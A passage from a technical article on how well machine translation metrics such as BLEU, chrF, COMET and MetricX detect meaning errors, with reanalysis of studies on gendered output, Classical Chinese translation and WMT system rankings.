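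This raised COMETKiwi 22's accuracy on Hindi to 74.0%, at the cost of several calls to a language model for each translation.

### When the reference fixes the gender

The metrics in the last two studies don't use a reference. In *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023) provide a comparison for metrics that do. They had Llama 2 translate sentences such as "I have friends who are orphans" into a masculine and a feminine version, then scored each version against both a masculine and a feminine reference. Their averages over nine languages show how much lower a version scored when its gender didn't match the reference.

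| Metric | Masculine reference, feminine output | Feminine reference, masculine output |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| chrF | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| COMET | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| BLEURT | 0.05 | 0.01 |

BLEU and chrF penalize a masculine output scored against a feminine reference about as much as the reverse. This follows from their formulas, because swapping an output and a reference of the same length doesn't change the number of matches. COMET and BLEURT penalize the mismatch less when the output is masculine and the reference feminine. This suggests a bias toward masculine forms but doesn't prove it, because the published scores have only two decimals and Llama's feminine versions may have had other faults that BLEU missed.

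String metrics have no learned preference for either gender, which is an advantage when the source makes a person's gender clear and the reference reproduces it. They penalize masculine and feminine errors even-handedly, but the penalty isn't proportionate to the error. In the same study, a gender mismatch lowered BLEU by about 15 points in Italian and by less than 2 in German.

The advantage disappears when the source leaves the gender open, as it does in these sentences. Both versions are then valid, but the feminine Italian output scored 44.9 on BLEU against the feminine reference and 26.7 against the masculine one. If most references in a test set use the masculine, BLEU will give higher scores to systems that default to it, even though its formula treats both genders the same. Supplying both references largely removes the problem. The feminine output then scored 45.7 and the masculine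 output 43.1.

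## Omitted words and wrong pronouns in translations from Classical Chinese

A string metric can penalize a wrong word only if the right word would have matched the reference, so it works worst when the translation and the reference share few words. Classical Chinese is an extreme case because it regularly leaves out subjects and objects and doesn't mark tense. Translators have to supply all of these, so two good English translations of the same sentence can share few words.

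Osvaldo Quinjica and colleagues at the University of Maryland studied translations from Classical Chinese in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026). BLEU scored a translation higher than the same words in shuffled order only 57.8% of the time. The chrF score drops slightly when a subject or object is missing and hardly changes when a pronoun is wrong. The paper's figures therefore don't support its conclusion that BLEU and chrF score translations with a missing subject or object higher than complete ones.

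### A correct translation with a BLEU score of 4

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics for Ancient Chinese to English Machine Translation* (Bennett, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes an example about raids by the Xianbei, a people on China's northern border.

| Reference | Machine translation |
|---|---|
| The Xianbi raided Jiuquan. | The Xianbei raided Jiuquan; |
| The numbers of their people increased day by day, and | their numbers grew daily, and |
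| there was no region of the border country | the border regions |
| which did not suffer from them. | suffered widespread harm. |

The two versions mean nearly the same thing, but with SacreBLEU's default settings the machine translation has a BLEU score of 4.1 out of 100. Ten of its 18 tokens and three of its 17 two-token sequences match the reference, but no longer sequences do. The brevity penalty also halves the score because the translation is much shorter than the 31-token reference.

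The translation has so few matches with the reference that an error can lower its BLEU score only slightly. Changing "their numbers" to "our numbers" lowers it by 0.1 points, while changing "their" to "our" in a translation identical to the reference would lower the score by 8.7. The translation would still score 4.1 if it said that the numbers "shrank" daily and that the border regions "enjoyed widespread peace", because none of the replaced words was in the reference.

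Omitting a word that doesn't match the reference can raise BLEU, as deleting "never" did in the dosage example. Translations worded less like the reference have more of these words. In this translation, eight of the 18 tokens don't match, although the brevity penalty would outweigh the gain from deleting one. Omissions can also raise chrF, since deleting characters that don't match raises precision without lowering recall.

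Low scores like this are normal for such texts. *MITRA-zh-eval* (Nehrdich, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested translations of Buddhist texts written in Chinese. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 9.0 on BLEU and 33.5 on chrF, but GEMBA, with another Gemini model as the judge, gave it 82.8 out of 100. On a separate set of 182 machine translations, BLEU and chrF correlated only weakly with the ratings of five specialists. The specialists also didn't agree well with each other, and the average correlation between pairs of them was 0.4.

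Some of the difference between a translation and its reference comes from errors. One phrase in the Buddhist texts means "things that are bound to perish" in its context. Given the phrase without the surrounding sentences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated it as "When the Dharma is abandoned" (the Dharma is the Buddha's teaching). This translation deserves a low score, but BLEU would give a similarly low score to a correct paraphrase.

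### Deliberately bad translations of ancient texts

Bennett and colleagues tested whether metrics can tell good translations from bad ones under these conditions, using 16,892 passages from a collection of texts from before 221 BCE, each with one human translation. GPT-4o translated every passage twice, once normally and once with instructions to introduce errors of accuracy, tense and word sense. Two readers of Classical Chinese compared the versions for 500 passages without knowing which was which, and picked the one meant to be good in 94.2% of cases. The last column of the table shows the average difference between the two scores divided by its standard deviation.

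| Metric | Good version scored higher | Average difference / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 72.2% | 0.44 |
| chrF++ | 80.4% | 0.76 |
| XCOMET | 88.0% | 1.13 |
| COMET-22 | 93.8% | 1.42 |
| MetricX-23 | 93.9% | 1.33 |
| MetricX-24 | 95.8% | 1.66 |

BLEU got a smaller share of these pairs right than it did for DEMETR's critical errors (80.3%), although these pairs should be easier because many of the bad versions contain several errors and some are absurd. In the bad version of the raid passage, people "often multiply their seeds" and "refuse to receive poison". The most likely reason for the lower share is that the references are worded very differently from the translations, though the comparison is rough because the two versions here also differ in harmless ways.

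BLEU has the smallest average score difference of the six metrics relative to how much that difference varies. Bennett and colleagues describe BLEU and chrF++ as more consistent than most of the learned metrics because their score differences vary less, but this is mainly an effect of the scales the metrics use.

In one pair, every metric except MetricX-24 ranked the bad translation above the good one. The reference describes "a solitary russet pear tree" that grows "on the left of the way". The bad translation has a pine tree on the right of the road, and its BLEU score is 16.6, mostly because it shares "There is a" and a few word pairs such as "on the" with the reference. The good translation has a solitary tree "growing by the roadside" and scores 3.0. The ranking is partly defensible, because the good translation leaves out "left" and puts the tree in a wood that the source doesn't mention.

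### Eight errors that matter to scholars

The Maryland study, which shares several of its researchers with Bennett's, used minimal pairs instead. Three specialists first reviewed various language models' translations of 150 difficult passages and identified eight kinds of error that could mislead a scholar. GPT-4o-mini then translated passages from the Chinese Text Project, an online library of premodern writings. The references were the still widely used translations by James Legge, a nineteenth-century missionary and scholar. GPT-4o-mini also inserted many of the errors, and simple rules inserted others, such as swapped pronouns and titles. The team also made three kinds of harmless change to test whether metrics tolerate them.

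Two annotators checked the results. Quinjica and colleagues report 1,031 error pairs and 334 harmless ones, with 67% agreement and a Cohen's κ of 0.58. But according to the appendix, both annotators accepted only 823 of the 1,031 error pairs and rejected the other 208. The 67% is the share of all pairs that both accepted. The annotators gave the same verdict on 84%, so they agreed more often than the paper suggests. Omissions were especially hard to insert cleanly, and both annotators accepted only 87 of the 180 pairs with a missing subject.

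To compare metrics with different scales, the team standardized each change in score (z-scoring) and fitted a mixed-effects model. The model estimates the average standardized fall for each metric and each kind of change, accounting for pairs that come from the same passage. The GEMBA column is for a version that used GPT-5 mini and was given the reference.

| Change | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | MetricX-24 | GEMBA |
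|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject omitted | −0.207 | −0.180 | +0.145 | +0.462 | +0.015 |
| Object omitted | −0.189 | −0.089 | +0.402 | about +0.7 | +0.149 |
| Wrong pronoun | +0.062 | −0.323 | +0.043 | +1.133 | +0.342 |
| Wrong word | −0.273 | −0.356 | −0.171 | +0.277 | +0.874 |
| Wrong title | −0.120 | −0.330 | −0.496 | −0.051 | −0.189 |
| Wrong tense | −0.289 | −0.389 | −0.448 | −0.149 | −0.447 |
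| Modern Chinese instead of English | +0.881 | +2.553 | +2.075 | −1.266 | +1.057 |
| Harmless: name repeated in Chinese characters | −0.109 | −0.349 | −0.488 | −0.314 | −0.728 |
| Harmless: space removed from a name | +0.502 | −0.355 | −0.530 | −0.249 | −0.558 |

Quinjica and colleagues interpret a negative value to mean that the metric rates the changed version as better. On that reading, BLEU and chrF rate translations as better when a subject or object is missing, and no metric reliably detects a wrong tense or a wrong title, such as "king" for "duke". BLEU is the only metric that penalizes removing a space from a name.

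A trivial difference in the spelling of a name can lower BLEU more than a wrong word can. Writing "Zilu" for "Zi Lu" replaces two tokens that probably matched the reference with one that doesn't, and when a translation has few matches, names are a large part of them.

### A negative value doesn't mean that the score rose

The rest of this reading depends on how the team standardized the scores. Z-scoring normally means:

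standardized fall = (fall in score − metric's average fall) / standard deviation of its falls

A negative value then shows only that the score fell by less than the average fall for that metric. If the team had divided by the standard deviation without subtracting the average, a negative value would mean that the score rose.

The published figures show that the average was subtracted. If it was, a metric's estimates must average zero when each is weighted by its number of pairs. With the appendix's counts of pairs that both annotators accepted, they do so almost exactly for BLEU, chrF and COMET-22. The chrF estimate for removing a space from a name also supports this. The team used SacreBLEU's version of chrF, which ignores spaces, so this edit can't change the score unless it also changes a capital letter. Its estimate of −0.355 must therefore mean roughly "no change".

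From that baseline, a missing subject lowered chrF by about 0.18 standard deviations, a missing object by about 0.27 and a wrong pronoun by 0.03. A wrong word had no effect on average. These falls can be converted to chrF points very roughly, because a translation into modern Chinese shares almost nothing with an English reference and so loses nearly its whole score. If the English translations scored about 35, close to Gemini's result on the Buddhist texts, a missing subject lowered the score by about 2 points, a missing object by about 3 and a wrong pronoun by less than half a point.

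It is harder to tell which value means "no change" for BLEU, because any of the edits might change its score. BLEU's values for omissions are slightly higher than those for wrong words and tenses, and a wrong word is unlikely to raise BLEU on average. So omissions probably lowered BLEU a little too, but the standard errors are too large to be sure.

A simpler way to compare the metrics is to subtract each metric's value for a harmless change from its value for an error. This cancels the average, so it gives the same answer whichever way the team standardized the scores. In the next table, the harmless change is the repeated name, as in "Zi Lu (子路)". A positive number means the metric penalized the error more than the repeated name.

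| Error | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | MetricX-24 | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject omitted | −0.10 | +0.17 | +0.63 | +0.78 | +0.74 |
| Object omitted | −0.08 | +0.26 | +0.89 | +1.0 | +0.88 |
| Wrong pronoun | +0.17 | +0.03 | +0.53 | +1.45 | +1.07 |
| Wrong word | −0.16 | −0.01 | +0.32 | +0.59 | +1.60 |
| Wrong title | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.54 |
| Wrong tense | −0.18 | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.17 | +0.28 |

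Judging by the standard errors, differences below about 0.25 for BLEU, 0.13 for chrF and 0.2 for the others could be due to chance. BLEU therefore didn't clearly penalize any of the six errors more than it penalized adding a few Chinese characters. chrF clearly penalized only the omissions more, which fits its emphasis on recall.

The learned metrics and GEMBA did better than Quinjica and colleagues report. They list GEMBA among the metrics that fail on omissions, but it penalized omissions about as much as COMET-22 did. GEMBA also penalized wrong titles clearly more than the harmless addition, and MetricX-24 probably did too. Only COMET-22 and the two string metrics seem to have missed wrong titles altogether. Every metric did poorly on wrong tenses.

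MetricX-24 is still among the strongest, and the team attributes this to its artificial training examples, but the published values make it look better than it is. Its score fell very little for translations into modern Chinese, which lowered its average fall and made its other falls look larger by comparison. chrF, by contrast, lost nearly all of its score on Chinese output, which raised both the average and the standard deviation of its falls and made every other fall look smaller.

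String metrics perform poorly on these texts with or without the standardization. Before the main test, the team counted how often each metric scored the original translation above two worthless translations.

| Metric | Above an unrelated translation | Above the same words shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 79.8% | 57.8% |
| chrF | 77.6% | 80.7% |
| COMET-22 | 92.2% | 99.7% |
| MetricX-24 | 96.1% | 100.0% |

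The paper takes these results as evidence that all the metrics pass a basic check, which is generous to BLEU and chrF. In DEMETR, both always ranked the real translation above an unrelated one, but here an unrelated text scored at least as well about a fifth of the time. Shuffling the words makes little difference to BLEU because a translation that shares no two-word sequence with the reference has no matching sequences for shuffling to break up.

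### Modern Greek, with the reference as the good translation

Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) built 1,850 English–Greek pairs for *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*. The good translation is the published reference, and the faulty one is a copy of it with one error. They didn't test string metrics. Such a test would have been pointless with this design, because BLEU and chrF would give every good translation 100 and nearly every faulty one a lower score.

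The results show that some of these errors are hard for language models even in a modern language. The team compared COMETKiwi, which doesn't need a reference translation, with five general-purpose sentence-embedding models.

| Error | COMETKiwi | Five embedding models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 99.3% | 81–93% |
| Pronoun or what it refers to | 89.3% | 40–61% |
| Tense or aspect | 82.7% | 47–71% |
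| Number | 89.3% | 97–99% |
| Date or time | 72.0% | 93–100% |

COMETKiwi was much better at pronouns and tenses but worse at numbers and dates. The embedding models detected nearly all the wrong numbers by measuring only the similarity of embeddings, which is further evidence that similar embeddings don't fully explain COMET's trouble with numbers.

### More references, or a list of accepted words

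The obvious remedy for a distant reference is to add more references. *PaliBench* (Metzger, 2026) collects several human translations for each of 1,700 passages from Buddhist texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. As with the dosage instruction, extra references do more to improve the scores of correct paraphrases than to expose errors, but this is still useful for these texts because their correct paraphrases otherwise score too low.

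Jiao and Sun (2026), in *From Shijing to English and German*, try something more selective on the *Book of Songs*, China's oldest collection of poetry. An expert listed 1,195 difficult expressions from 160 poems, with several accepted translations of each. One character in a wedding poem, for example, can be "wed", "marriage" or "bride". The accuracy score for a poem is:

accuracy = listed expressions with an accepted translation / all listed expressions in the poem

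Checking a translation against an expert's list of difficult words is still string matching, but it ignores the rest of the wording, so a free translation isn't penalized if it gets those words right. It would miss a swapped pronoun or an omitted "not" unless the expert had listed that word, and it rejects good synonyms that aren't on the list. Jiao and Sun report that their full measure agrees with expert ratings much better than standard metrics do. That measure also scores rhyme and repetition and uses an LLM to judge imagery, so the better agreement can't be attributed to the list alone.

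## Comparing whole systems, where most BLEU scores are used

When researchers use BLEU to compare whole systems, a type of error that changes the meaning barely affects the score unless it is common. If 1% of a system's sentences contain a wrong number, a BLEU score of 40 falls by about 0.08, but two systems generally need to differ by about 0.9 for the difference to be statistically reliable. Learned metrics have the same problem to a lesser degree.

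BLEU and chrF rank translation systems better than their results on single errors might suggest. They were near the bottom of WMT's ranking of metrics in 2024, but in 2025 they ranked systems more accurately than COMET-22 did.

### The case for string metrics

The main defence of BLEU, from Papineni and colleagues, is that chance differences in wording average out over a whole test set. If all systems lose about the same amount for harmless synonyms, the better one still scores higher. On this view, the dosage example shows only that nobody should use BLEU on single sentences.

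String metrics also have practical advantages. They take very little compute and work in any language that has a reference translation. Their formulas are fixed, so anyone with the same output, reference and settings gets the same score, whereas COMET-22's results on ACES changed from one year to the next. Because they have no training data, they can't acquire a bias from training towards masculine forms or particular kinds of text.

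However, averaging cancels differences in wording only if they sometimes favor one system and sometimes the other. If one system consistently paraphrases more freely than another, a larger test set only makes its lower score more certain. Averaging also reduces the effect of rare errors on the score.

### One wrong number in a hundred sentences

Suppose every sentence in a test set has 15 tokens, and a share f of them contain one wrong word with at least three tokens on either side. As in the dosage example, the wrong word affects one of the 15 single words, two of the 14 two-word sequences and so on. If these n-grams would otherwise have matched the reference as often as any others, then for small f:

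relative fall in BLEU ≈ f × (1/15 + 2/14 + 3/13 + 4/12) / 4 ≈ 0.19 × f

For a system with a BLEU score of 40, that is a loss of 0.08 points if 1% of sentences have the error and 0.8 points if 10% do. If the wrong word can be anywhere in the sentence, the average losses are slightly smaller, at 0.07 and 0.7.

The assumed match rate is probably too low for numbers, which translators usually write the same way. If 70% of the system's words match overall but its numbers would always have matched, the loss at 1% rises from 0.08 to about 0.11 points. For antonyms, the loss is probably below 0.08, because the original word often wouldn't have matched. A missing "not" in 1% of sentences lowers BLEU by about 0.07 points, or 0.05 if the system's output is long enough overall to avoid the brevity penalty.

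*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) estimated how large a score difference must be before it is likely to be statistically significant. The study compared pairs of real systems using bootstrap resampling, which draws many random samples from the test set and checks how consistently the same system scores higher. For an 80% chance of significance, BLEU scores had to differ by 0.97 points for English–German, 0.93 for English–Spanish and 0.89 for Japanese–Chinese. Many researchers treat 0.5 points as enough. In the calculation above, a system would need a wrong number in about 12% of its sentences to fall that far behind.

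If two systems were identical except for the wrong numbers, the test could detect a much smaller difference, because every change in the score would be in the same direction. Real competing systems word most sentences differently, and the resulting variation in scores hides the effect of a few errors.

A significant difference in BLEU also doesn't mean that people would notice a difference in quality. Lavie and colleagues pooled 14 language pairs from WMT 2025 and found that systems had to differ by 3.0 BLEU points, or 2.8 chrF points, for an 80% chance that human ratings would also differ significantly. A BLEU difference of 3.0 corresponds to a wrong number in about 38% of the 15-token sentences. The 2024 estimates for single language pairs ranged from 1.4 to 11 BLEU points, but they were much less reliable because each used only about 15 systems.

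### Learned metrics and human ratings dilute errors too

Errors made by real systems provide a check on this calculation. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) divided the MQM errors in five WMT test sets into adequacy errors, which affect meaning, and fluency errors, which affect grammar and naturalness. It compared translations of the same segment that had equal fluency scores but different adequacy scores. For each MQM point lost on adequacy, BLEU fell by 1.2 points on average and chrF by 1.1. A major error counts as 5 MQM points, so a major adequacy error lowers a segment's BLEU by about 6 points on average.

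If 1% of segments have such an error, the average BLEU score falls by about 0.06, close to the 0.08 calculated for a wrong number. For each metric, the last column of the table divides the significance threshold from WMT 2024 by the fall in score for one major error. The result is the share of segments that would need a major error for the average score to fall by the threshold.

| Metric | Fall for one major adequacy error | Difference needed for significance | Share of segments needed |
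|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 6.0 | 0.89–0.97 | 15–16% |
| chrF | 5.4 | 0.77–0.89 | 14–16% |
| COMET-22 | 0.05 | 0.0043–0.0055 | 9–11% |
| MetricX-24 | 1.9 | 0.11–0.15 | 6–8% |

(For MetricX-24, a higher score is worse, so its score rises.)

These shares are rough because they assume that each extra MQM point has the same effect, and because the falls are averages over all kinds of adequacy error. If the errors were wrong numbers, COMET-22 would presumably need a much higher share, since COMET's 2020 and 2021 versions penalized them so little. The table still suggests that replacing BLEU with MetricX-24 roughly halves the number of serious errors needed for a visible difference. None of the four metrics would reveal an error that occurs in one segment out of a hundred.

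Shayegh and colleagues also report a version of these sensitivities that adjusts for how widely each metric's scores vary. It gives 0.59 for both COMET-22 and MetricX-24, 0.38 for BLEU and 0.15 for chrF. The chrF figure is odd because it implies that chrF scores vary more than twice as much as BLEU scores among translations of the same segment. Averaging over five quite different test sets may have distorted it.

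Averaging dilutes errors in human scores as well. A major error in 1% of segments adds 0.05 to a system's average MQM score. This would hardly matter among the English–German systems at WMT 2024, where GPT-4 averaged 1.58 and several others were close behind. It would be easier to notice among the English–Spanish systems, where GPT-4 averaged only 0.12 and the next best system 0.20. Human raters also have the advantage that they don't penalize harmless rewording. A system with a BLEU score of 40 has lost 60 points, many of them for perfectly good wording, so the few hundredths of a point lost to a wrong number are hard to detect.

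### How accurately BLEU and chrF rank systems

WMT tests metrics at system level by comparing their rankings with human ones. From 2021 to 2023 it used pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric orders as the human raters do, following a 2021 study by Kocmi and colleagues. Since 2024 it has used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which also takes account of how certain each ranking is:

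SPA = average over all system pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Here p comes from a significance test of whether one system is better than the other, run once on the human scores and once on the metric's scores. Suppose the human ratings clearly favour system A, with p = 0.01. A metric that can't separate the systems has a p of about 0.5 and scores 0.51 for this pair. One that clearly favours system B, with p = 0.99, scores 0.02. A metric with no useful information therefore scores roughly 0.5 or a little higher overall.

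The table gives the average SPA for several metrics. The 2024 results use human ratings from two schemes, MQM for three language pairs and the simpler Error Span Annotation (ESA) for nine. The last column covers only the 2025 systems that their developers probably did not tune to a metric.

| Metric | 2024, MQM | 2024, ESA | 2025, all systems | 2025, untuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.663 | 0.791 | 0.770 | 0.769 |
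| chrF | 0.699 | 0.818 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.823 | 0.865 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX (24-Hybrid, then 25) | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| GEMBA (ESA, then v2) | 0.846 | 0.815 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| Control that sees only the source | 0.511 | 0.549 | 0.509 | 0.495 |

The learned metrics do better in both 2024 columns. In the official ranking for that year, which also counts segment-level accuracy, chrF came 20th and BLEU 23rd of 26. Freitag and colleagues found that learned metrics did better in all four kinds of text they tested: news, fiction, speech and social media.

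BLEU's worst result was for English–Spanish, where it scored 0.512. The control, which never sees the translation and so can't tell one system from another, scored 0.580. The systems were very good, so there were few errors to separate them. Closeness to the reference is also a poor measure of quality when a machine translation is better than the reference, and when professionals rated both, seven systems had better average scores than the reference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reference, because for speech the raters judged translations against an automatic transcript, while the human translators had worked from the correct text. But the reference also did worse than GPT-4 on news and fiction.

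In 2025, chrF came tenth and BLEU joint twelfth of 45 metrics at system level, both ahead of COMET-22 and MetricX-25. GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, came first with an SPA score of 0.849. The results hardly changed when Lavie and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary pairwise accuracy (0.767 for BLEU, 0.783 for chrF and 0.701 for COMET-22). They ran this check because the rankings might have depended on the new measure, particularly as SPA averages BLEU's sentence scores instead of pooling the matches over the test set.

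COMET-22 did worse than in 2024 partly because some translation systems had been tuned to raise scores from metrics such as COMET. Without those systems, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU, while BLEU and chrF barely changed. The tuning therefore explains why COMET-22 trailed BLEU, but not why it lost the clear lead it had in 2024. The harder texts and wider range of languages probably contributed. Lavie and colleagues also used chrF to select the inputs that the systems translated most differently and had people rate only those, which may have helped the string metrics a little.

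The accuracy of BLEU and chrF depends heavily on the quality of the references. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which human raters ranked the reference clearly first with pairs in which they ranked it near the middle. BLEU and chrF were about 0.15 less accurate with the weaker references, while COMET-22 was only 0.04 less accurate. Several reference-free language models did better on the pairs with weaker references.

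The string metrics did worse in the 2026 results reproduced in *Hy-MT3*, as described earlier. *Hy-MT3* also cites that year's official findings paper, subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". If small models are good enough, BLEU's low computing needs are becoming a weaker reason to prefer it.

### A good ranking doesn't require noticing the errors

A metric can rank systems correctly even if errors of meaning have little effect on its scores. A system that drops negations is probably weaker in other ways too, so its wording is likely to match the reference less often. This best explains how chrF can rank systems fairly well while barely penalizing a wrong pronoun. It also suggests that chrF will fail to correctly rank two systems that write equally well but differ in how often they get the facts wrong.

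Shayegh and colleagues come close to testing this. In their five test sets, 26% to 33% of the system pairs were discordant, meaning that one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency. The table gives the share of pairs each metric ranked correctly when one system was better on both, and how often the metric scored the more adequate system higher when adequacy and fluency conflicted. For the last column, the team built artificial systems from the ranked translations of each segment. The first system used the most adequate translation of every segment, the second used the second most adequate, and so on. The team then built another set in the same way, ranking by fluency.

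| Metric | Correct when one system is better on both | Favours adequacy in a conflict | Same, with the artificial systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74% | 71% | 59% |
| chrF | 76% | 71% | 65% |
| COMET-22 | 90% | 67% | 73% |
| MetricX-24 | 94% | 64% | 70% |

With real systems, BLEU and chrF seem to favour adequacy slightly more than the learned metrics do. This is some evidence against the common assumption that overlap with a reference mainly measures style. But real systems vary more in adequacy than in fluency. With the artificial systems, which balance the two, BLEU favours adequacy only 59% of the time, while both learned metrics do so at least 70% of the time. The artificial systems are unrealistic, and the results for individual test sets were noisy, so a difference of a few points means little.

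The first column is the more serious problem for string metrics. When one system is better on both counts, the choice should be easy, yet BLEU gets about a quarter of these pairs wrong. Over all pairs, its accuracy was 73%, against 74% for chrF, 85% for COMET-22 and 88% for MetricX-24. A model that the team trained to judge fluency from the translation alone reached 70%. (These figures use sentence-level BLEU and chrF, averaged over the test set.)

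### Where learned metrics are less safe

The clearest risk is that developers tune their systems to COMET. If they use it to choose among candidate translations or to train a system, COMET scores rise more than quality does. Koehn, Marie and colleagues (2024) warn that such systems get artificially high scores in their automatic evaluation of WMT 2024 entries. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gives a similar warning about systems that use reference-free metrics to rerank translations or choose them by minimum Bayes risk decoding. Few developers now tune systems to BLEU or chrF, so these metrics are a useful check. If a system gains on COMET but not on chrF, the cause may be tuning or freer wording.

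Learned metrics are also less reliable for languages and subjects missing from their training data. Lavie and colleagues warn that these metrics are likely to give overly low scores to translations into languages with little training data. Freitag and colleagues cite a study of biomedical translation by Zouhar and colleagues, in which trained metrics seemed overfitted to the kinds of text WMT uses. A test on African languages found that metrics still had considerable trouble with translations from English into Luo and Twi. chrF, by contrast, treats all languages alike, though it needs a good reference.

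String metrics detected output in the wrong language easily in ACES, but the results from WMT 2025 are less favourable. Some systems there wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The automatic filter that selected systems for human evaluation had flagged no major problem. Lavie and colleagues then tested how well each metric could pick out catastrophic translations, defined as those that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives F1 scores at the best cut-off for each metric.

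| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| COMETKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Control that sees only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic figures look high only because so many of the translations were catastrophic. If 61% of the translations were bad, flagging every translation would give an F1 of 76%, which is exactly what the control scored. BLEU and chrF were slightly better than COMET-22 for Bhojpuri and much worse for Serbian. The Serbian result is surprising because Latin letters should match almost nothing in a Cyrillic reference. Many of the references may have been in Latin letters too, which would explain the result, but this is a guess.

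### What current guidance recommends

WMT's organisers have advised against BLEU for years. The report on the 2022 metrics task was subtitled "Stop using BLEU – neural metrics are better and more robust". Koehn and colleagues left BLEU and chrF out of their 2024 evaluation because they agree poorly with human ratings, citing that report and the 2021 study by Kocmi and colleagues. The 2025 results are a reason to give this advice less firmly, at least when the replacement is COMET-22, but Lavie and colleagues still encourage researchers to move to newer metrics.

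More specifically, they advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. They also insist that their thresholds only aid intuition and don't replace a significance test or human evaluation. Researchers who report BLEU should include the SacreBLEU settings, because how the program splits text into words affects the score. Lavie and colleagues used separate settings for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

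References may also become less suitable for string metrics. For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT planned to use corrected machine translations or automatically generated and selected references, instead of having people translate from scratch. A corrected machine translation keeps much of the original system's wording, so BLEU and chrF would probably favour that system and others that produce similar wording.

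The 2026 task also requires metrics to label each segment as error-free or not, and scores the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient. This suits the needs of a patient leaflet publisher better than a system average does, because each passage with a wrong dose counts as a separate case. But the test gives the same weight to missing a translation error that would cause an overdose as to missing a minor error.
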